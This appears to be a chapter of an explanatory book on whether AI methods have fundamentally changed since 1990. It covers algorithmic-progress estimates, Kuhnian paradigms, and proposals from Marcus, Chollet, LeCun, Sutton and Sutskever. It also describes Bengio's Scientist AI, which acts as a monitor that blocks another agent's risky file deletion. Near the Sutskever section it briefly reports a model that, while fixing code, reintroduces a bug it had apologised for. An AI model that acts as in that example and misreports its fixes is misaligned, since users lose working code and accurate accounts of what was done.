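At least one serious fault of the old recipe has gone, although people who make the continuity claim usually also say that its faults must remain. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each layer, and with the spam filter's curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the slope in each factor is at most 0.25. If the weights are around 1, the signal that reaches a layer ten steps back is at most 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, or about one part in a million, so the early layers learn almost nothing. This problem, called the vanishing gradient,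 largely explains why deep networks trained so badly in the 1980s. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed it in 1991.

Residual connections are the modern remedy for vanishing gradients. A layer outputs *x* + *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), so its slope is 1 + *f*′(*x*). When *f*′(*x*) is tiny, the slope stays close to 1, and the error signal can still pass back to earlier layers. Networks with hundreds of layers depend on this change.

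Marcus's network couldn't copy the last digit of an odd number. This was another weakness of a particular design, and other designs avoid it. Poor performance under distribution shift has lasted much longer because it comes from learning by example rather than from any one architecture. The age of the method is therefore a poor guide to which faults will last.

### How much better the methods have become

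Researchers measure progress in methods by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss. If an old method takes 10²⁰ operations and a new one takes 10¹⁹ to reach the same loss, the gain is 10.

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used hundreds of published language models to estimate the gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Training computation grew roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period, so better methods made up about 38% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill has argued that the 22,000 figure may be around ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to be bigger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

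Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this number. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the weakened version needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. The components and the move to the transformer together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7. Even after the researchers allowed for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested, the total factor stayed below 100.

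Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained larger models. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that was the usual choice for language before 2017. As computation increased, the transformer's loss fell along a steeper curve. If the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−x) for the old method and C^(−y) for the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

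f ∝ C^(1 − x/y)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. With *x* = 0.08 and *y* = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, where C is the amount of computation, so 100,000 times the computation makes the gain ten times larger. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023.

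| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (the gains multiply) | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the second as the correction of a mistake. Until the Chinchilla study, developers had made their models too big for their training data. The transformer is therefore the only big invention on the list.

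The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so 352 comes from a very long extrapolation, and years of tuning LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is also lower than the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. But the conclusion that the smaller changes add little fits with other evidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better designs gave a gain of 3.7 and better data a gain of 12. Their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the 3.7 doesn't include any gain from the switch to transformers.

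Patel and Han used small models, which probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data. They also warn against dismissing the work on designs. Very large training runs tend to break down because gradients explode or memory runs out, and much of this work aimed to prevent that. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this benefit, because it compares methods only where both work.

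The apparent rate of progress can depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger transformers but invents nothing new after the first model. All of them share the same "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

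### Estimates that include later training

Loss in pretraining leaves out much of what developers have done since 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured capability directly, by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In three families of Llama models, each of which kept the same recipe at different sizes, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. The best models improved by 0.297 points a year more than their extra computation could explain. The gain in efficiency is then

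e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

At this rate, a developer could match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. The factor of six is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because the value of extra computation differed across the three families. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, so better methods would account for roughly half of the improvement.

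MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, counting later training as well as pretraining. A comment on the essay's LessWrong version objects that a few models, such as Grok 3, drive this result. Their developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models looked very efficient by comparison. That seems a good reason not to use the higher figure for the field as a whole.

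Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's private data, thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from his article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but reinforcement learning brought their scores on Anthropic's capability index to 130, 133 and 140. An estimate based on pretraining loss would show almost no progress between them.

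None of these numbers measures reliability. A model could reach the same loss or benchmark score with a sixth of the computation and still answer the same question differently on different days.

### The methods of 1990 on today's computers

If the continuity claim is right, the methods of 1990 should do very well on modern computers. AlexNet was close to a test of this for images because, according to Understanding AI, its architecture differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. One of those networks, described in 1998, had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the right label was among AlexNet's top five guesses for 85% of pictures, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

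LeCun couldn't have trained a network like AlexNet in the early 1990s. No chip then was as powerful as a 2012 graphics processor, and nobody had enough labelled pictures. When Fei-Fei Li's team planned ImageNet, they calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to label it. They finished in two years only because they could hire workers around the world through an Amazon website. But AlexNet also used shifted pictures and dropout, the two changes that helped Karpathy's network most, so it wasn't a pure test of old methods.

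Old methods would do worse on language. An LSTM would need an estimated 3,360 times as much computation to match a 2023 transformer. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so it would take almost six years of growth to make up the difference. This suggests that an LSTM could eventually have produced something like a 2023 language model, though after a long delay.

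In practice, the delay would probably be longer, because counting operations ignores how well a network suits modern chips. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits these chips much better than an LSTM, which has to read one token after another. LSTMs also improved on the recurrent networks of 1990, which had no remedy for the vanishing gradient, a problem that faster computers alone do little to fix. A 1990 researcher given today's computers would probably produce a good image recogniser but a poor chatbot, though nobody has run the experiment at full scale.

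Slow computers also made good ideas hard to recognise. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. Someone who could afford only the smaller run might reasonably abandon the design. Better hardware therefore helped researchers find better methods as well as run old ones, which makes it difficult to separate the contributions of hardware and methods.

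### What would count as a fundamental change

People who say that nothing fundamental has changed often have a scientific revolution in mind. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the standard account of these in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal periods, scientists solve puzzles within a shared paradigm, which includes assumptions, methods and model solutions that students learn to imitate. When they can't solve a puzzle, they usually blame their own efforts and not the paradigm. Some failures persist and start to seem like anomalies, results that the paradigm should be able to handle but can't. If enough of these accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and a revolution may follow, in which a new paradigm changes both the methods and the questions that seem worth asking. Kuhn also argued that scientists don't abandon a paradigm until they have another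 to replace it.

By this standard, computer vision had a revolution in 2012. Previous winners of the ImageNet competition had used support vector machines, a mathematically elegant method that many researchers then preferred. Li recalled that most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact". Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field was using neural networks. The revolution's central algorithm dated from the 1980s or earlier, so a new paradigm doesn't need a new learning rule.

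"Paradigm" can also describe smaller or more recent changes. Li said that before ImageNet, people were working in "completely different paradigms" with very little data, which implies that using big datasets is a paradigm of its own. Ho, Denain and colleagues call the arrival of reasoning models a "paradigm shift", although these models are still transformers that learn by backpropagation. There has been only one paradigm since the 1980s if it is defined as "train a network by gradient descent", but several if it is defined by what researchers do all day, because writing instructions for a pretrained model is very different work from LeCun's.

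Kuhn was writing about natural science, and his idea of a paradigm doesn't fit engineering perfectly. Einstein's physics contradicts parts of Newton's, so a physicist can't fully accept both. But a transformer doesn't contradict a convolutional network, and engineers often combine the two in one system.

His idea of an anomaly is more useful for judging the sceptics' case. Every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, so the errors that matter are those that survive years of competent work. Games with unfamiliar rules looked like an anomaly in the spring of 2026, when the best models scored under 1%, but that puzzle was solved by September. False answers to factual questions are falling more slowly. Go programs' blind spot for rings of stones is a better candidate for an anomaly, because it has survived several defences designed to remove it.

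### Why old foundations don't set a ceiling

Somers worried that backpropagation, then a 30-year-old idea, might yield little further progress. Researchers have kept using it in the nine years since, and models have gone from captioning a girl brushing her teeth as a boy with a baseball bat to proving major conjectures. Somers only raised the possibility of a plateau, but his reason for expecting one was weak, because an idea's age does not determine its limits.

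Schmidhuber's comparison with cars illustrates this. Engineers know from thermodynamics, not from the engine's age, that a petrol engine can turn only part of its fuel's energy into motion. A comparable argument about neural networks would have to identify something that gradient descent can't learn and another method can. The theorems about learning and hallucination don't do this, because they apply to the other method as well.

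Progress since 1990 does not guarantee further progress. Neural networks are still trained with backpropagation, but their advances also depended on graphics processors and ImageNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large-scale reinforcement learning from 2024. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suspect that future gains may depend on another such change. If they are right, the next big improvement could keep backpropagation and still require a new idea.

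## Proposals for a different paradigm

Many researchers doubt that present methods will be enough. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of those who answered the question doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

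Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had recently said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. But the question was about scaling up all current approaches, not improving them. Someone who expected AGI from better ways of training the same networks could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

The survey contains only a few hints about what should come next. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report also saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. Most proposals for a new paradigm start from one or two of these weaknesses.

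### Marcus's hybrids of networks and symbols

In a 1998 experiment by Gary Marcus, networks that could copy even numbers failed on odd ones. He has since argued that networks are good at recognising patterns but bad at rules with variables, such as "whatever *x* is, output *x*". In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrids that combine networks with a symbolic program, which stores facts explicitly and reasons with rules. The copying rule then works for a digit in any position, because it doesn't depend on which digits appeared in training.

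Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is one such hybrid. A symbolic program derives everything that follows from the known facts about a diagram. If that doesn't yield a proof, a language model suggests adding a point or a line, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier system solved 10. The program checks every step, so a bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

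This was strong evidence for hybrids until July 2025, when language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary prose, without a symbolic program. However, people had to grade those proofs. Symbolic methods still have the advantage when a guarantee matters and someone can state the problem exactly. AAAI gives the example of checking computer hardware and software.

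The usual reply to Marcus is that current language models are already hybrids, since they call tools and run code. A model asked about Oliver's kiwis can write "44 + 58 + 2 × 44" and have Python calculate the total. Marcus largely agrees, and in 2025 he described such systems as an accidental vindication of his view. If these systems count, part of the new paradigm already exists, and it still includes a large neural network. The remaining disagreement is over which part should control the system. In current systems the network determines when to use a tool and what input to give it, whereas Marcus wants explicit knowledge and reasoning to be central.

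A hybrid removes only some errors. Python will add correctly, but if the network's code wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis, Python will still return the wrong answer, 185. Most of the remaining errors come from turning a messy situation into symbols, which is often the hardest part of the job outside mathematics and software.

### Chollet's program synthesis

François Chollet's diagnosis is similar, but he puts more weight on how a system adapts to something new. Deep Learning with Python describes a network as a smooth curve, which suits image recognition but not exact procedures. In Chollet's example, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of addition problems becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it never learns the method of carrying digits that children are taught at school.

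He also says that a network would need tens of thousands of trial launches or more to land a rocket on the Moon, while people can work out a route from physics and succeed within a few attempts. The comparison somewhat understates how much observation people relied on, since the physics itself took centuries to develop from observations. It still shows why he wants systems to build explicit models, because a compact theory can apply to cases far from the data that led to it.

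Program synthesis means searching for a program that reproduces the given examples, which is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 basic operations, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, programs of five steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search. If it narrows each step to the three most promising operations, only 3⁵ = 243 programs are left to try. If the right operation is among the three 95% of the time, the right program is among those 243 about 77% of the time. The network's errors then mostly cause the search to find no program, which is better than a confident wrong answer because the system can detect the failure.

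Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried a version of this on Chollet's first ARC test in 2024. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved 50% of a public set of puzzles, far above GPT-4o's usual score. o3 later did better by reasoning in words. GPT-6 Astra's notation for the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games is fairly close to what Chollet had in mind, although a trained network produced it.

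A program that fits every example can still be the wrong one. "Copy all the digits" and "copy three digits, then write 0" both fit Marcus's training data. A search that prefers short programs would choose the first and so get the odd numbers right, which is an improvement in inductive bias. But if all the spam in the training data contained "free" and came from strangers, this preference would not help, because the two possible rules are equally short. Many useful abilities, such as recognising a cat, also have no known short program, so the system would still need a network for them.

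### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks the main fault of language models is what they learn to predict. His best-known objection is that errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another, but his broader complaint is that text contains too little information about the physical world. In an interview quoted in *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Wells, 2026), he said that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" and called the idea of scaling them up to human level "simply false". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said again in Paris in July that they are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

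His alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes a certain action. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, therefore predicts a summary of the next scene. An encoder *E* turns each scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor *P* tries to work out the later list from the earlier one:

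loss = ‖P(E(now), action) − E(later)‖²

Training adjusts both parts, so the encoder can learn to leave out the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. But if the encoder gives every scene the same list of numbers, the loss is zero even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they have to add a term or constraint to prevent it.

To plan, the system generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a project from LeCun's time there, was trained on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but too unreliable for factory use.

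LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Wells reports that the company had no product and about a dozen staff in early June. Two papers from LeCun's circle appeared in late May. One gave a formal proof about the architecture, and the other presented a benchmark on which current world models were brittle.

In October, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gave a stronger result. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and pictures, come to represent the world in the same way. The paper proved that separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if they are trained on pairs of observations of the same scene. Predicting the next token is a poor version of this procedure because it pairs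 two parts of one document. On the same text, training with good pairs took 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with image networks. A text model with 109 million weights agreed with the image networks better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion.

This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn some things about the visual world. However, Balestriero and LeCun mostly measured agreement between representations. A model could match an image network's representations closely and still answer questions badly, so the 42-fold saving may not carry over to the tasks people use language models for.

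World models would also make errors. A ten-step plan repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back into it, so mistakes can build up, much as LeCun says they do in generated text. The encoder may also discard a detail that seldom matters, such as a small object in the road, in a case where it does. LeCun's colleagues are working on part of this problem. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts during planning when, for instance, an object weighs less than the model predicted.

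### Sutton's learning from experience

Richard Sutton wants this kind of adjustment to be the main way AI systems learn. He objects that language models learn what people would write without finding out whether it works. Their weights also stay fixed in use, so a model can repeat a mistake the next day. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

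The central tool is a value function *V*, an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation. After each step the agent corrects its estimate, using the reward *r* it has just received and its estimate for the new situation *s*′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then loses a piece and lowers the estimate to 20%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The program makes this update without waiting for the game to end.

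Learning from experience has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it is harder to do continually in a large network. For *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet classes after another. As the network gradually lost its ability to learn, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear classifier. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time prevented this loss, so the problem can be at least partly fixed without abandoning backpropagation.

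Of all the proposals, continual learning deals most directly with distribution shift. A spam filter that learned from each complaint would catch new kinds of scam soon after they appeared, though it would usually have to miss a few first. Continual learning also makes reliability harder to establish, because a test result describes only the weights on the day of the test. An agent that changes daily could lose a safe habit as easily as gain a useful one, and spammers could send false complaints to mislead it. Experience also teaches an agent only about the situations it encounters. KataGo learned Go entirely from its own games and still had a blind spot for rings of stones.

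### Sutskever's search for a principle of generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), believes that something more basic is missing. He explained his view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models do very well on hard tests yet affect the economy much less than those results suggest. They can also fail in ways that seem bizarre. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one, then apologises and brings back the first when the user points this out.

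Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. He also suspected that companies choose training problems that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first student.

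In his view, more practice of the same kind would not fix this. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could invest in bigger training runs with little risk. But the supply of data is finite, and the runs are already enormous. He said a hundred times the scale would make things different "for sure", but he didn't believe it would transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

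Patel divided this into two problems: models need far more data than people do, and they are harder to teach. A researcher can train a student by talking through code, without an automatic check that rewards each right answer. Sutskever partly explains the second problem by saying that people have a very robust value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once when they are driving badly, without a teacher grading every turn. He also mentioned a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and then took hours to choose socks, which may mean that emotions are part of this value function. However, he thinks a value function mainly speeds up learning, and that anything learned with one could also be learned without it.

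He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely, so there is no mechanism to examine and no result to compare with other methods. He cited people's ability to generalise well as evidence that a solution exists. He acknowledged one possible obstacle, that each human neuron may do more computation than researchers assume.

Ilya Sutskever doesn't think his company, SSI, which had raised $3 billion, needs the most computing power to find a new paradigm. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer became famous only after it had worked well at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Since the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with computation, a small company might find the right idea and still not recognise it.

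Progress in the year after the interview supports only half of his argument. Models improved enormously with far less than a hundredfold increase in training computation, so research did matter more than scale. But as far as anyone has disclosed, that research refined pretraining and reinforcement learning and didn't require a new principle of generalisation.

### How much data people learn from

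The claim that people need less data is hard to assess because evolution may have prepared them for much of what they learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, which no network trained from scratch could do. Sutskever accepts the evolutionary explanation for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He thinks this suggests that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

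His reply is good but not conclusive, because programming may draw on older abilities such as language and planning, and an adult beginner has some 20 years of other learning to build on. The fair comparison is with a pretrained model given a new task, and in that comparison the gap has narrowed. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most levels of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games.

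LeCun questions whether people get by on less data at all. In one version of his calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model's 30 trillion training tokens, at about three bytes each, amount to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. An earlier version of this comparison, from 2024, assumed ten times as much data from the eyes and less text. The last row of the table counts only words, using an estimate from the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text.

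| What is counted | Person | Language model | Person compared with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, LeCun's 2024 version | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ by age 4 | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 times as much |
| Bytes, later version | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ by age 4 | 9 × 10¹³ | 1.3 times as much |
| Words | about 10⁸ by age 13 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 1/200,000 as much |

Whether people are extremely efficient learners or not efficient at all therefore depends on what counts as data. Counting everything that reaches the eyes exaggerates how much data a child needs, because one moment looks much like the next and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. But children also learn what words mean from seeing and touching things, so counting only words leaves out much of what they learn from. LeCun's calculation supports his own proposal better than it supports Sutskever's, because it implies that models need different data more than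 a better way of learning.

The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have contributed. The genome's roughly 3 billion letters hold two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total, while a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2,000,000 megabytes. So evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained network, but it could have provided a very good inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is better at every possible problem, so "better machine learning" has to mean a bias that suits the problems people face.

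Even if someone found that bias and built it into a machine, the machine would still learn from a finite number of examples. It might need only three variations on a ring of stones where KataGo needs thousands, which would make it much more reliable. But it would have no way to know a stranger's birthday, and it would sometimes guess wrong about cases that fit two rules equally well. The learned part of every other proposal has the same limits.

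### Designs with safety guarantees

Some researchers accept that learned systems will make errors but want a guarantee about the consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing can't show that a powerful system will never do something catastrophic. Their design has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour is safe according to the model and the specification. This extends proof checking from software to physical effects. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a similar programme.

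A guarantee might state that the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most ε. That is a statement about the model of the world. If the model's probability for any outcome can differ from the true one by up to δ, then

true risk ≤ ε + δ

If the model could be off by one in 1,000, a proof that the risk is below one in a million only guarantees a limit of about one in 1,000. Engineers can make this error tiny for a computer chip, but nobody knows how to measure it for the effects of a new drug or a policy announcement. The specification has the same weakness as in verified software, since it allows any outcome that nobody thought to forbid.

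Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also worked on that paper and has a related proposal called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think the danger comes from training AI to pursue goals or imitate people, who also have goals. Scientist AI would only explain data and answer questions. It would consider many theories *T* at once and weight each by how probable it is given the data *D*. To judge whether an action *a* proposed by another AI system is harmful, it would calculate

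P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the folder is unused. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it holds the only copy of some customer records. The probability of harm is therefore 10%, so a safeguard with a limit of 1% would block the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would delete the folder.

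This approach addresses a fault in ordinary training, which picks one of the many networks that fit the data and ignores the rest. But the sum includes only theories the system has generated. There are also far too many theories to sum exactly, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train a neural network to approximate the answer, and that network could be wrong in unfamiliar cases. Their paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to carry it out. If the plan works, more errors should end in a refusal or a request for help and fewer in harm, which could be worthwhile even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

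### Whether AI systems could find a successor

AI models may be able to help people find the next paradigm. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models direct AI research. Each of the eight tasks is a problem such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments on one graphics chip, using up to 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

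The main measure is how much less computation a model needs than an expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

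The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than their speed at reaching a good solution. Quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most combined or adjusted published techniques, and none contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human submissions also had no new components; 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on a single chip is probably not enough to expect anyone to develop a successor to the transformer.

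In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, a weakness that matters for finding new methods. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models also seemed to depend on having a clear score to aim for. When the scoring method was hidden on four tasks, the efficiency of both models tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

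TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and the evidence on that is less favourable. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This kind of judgement is hard to score because experts don't always agree. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. On the evidence so far, models can already speed up work on any of the proposals for a different paradigm once someone has chosen it, but they are less helpful for deciding which one is worth pursuing.
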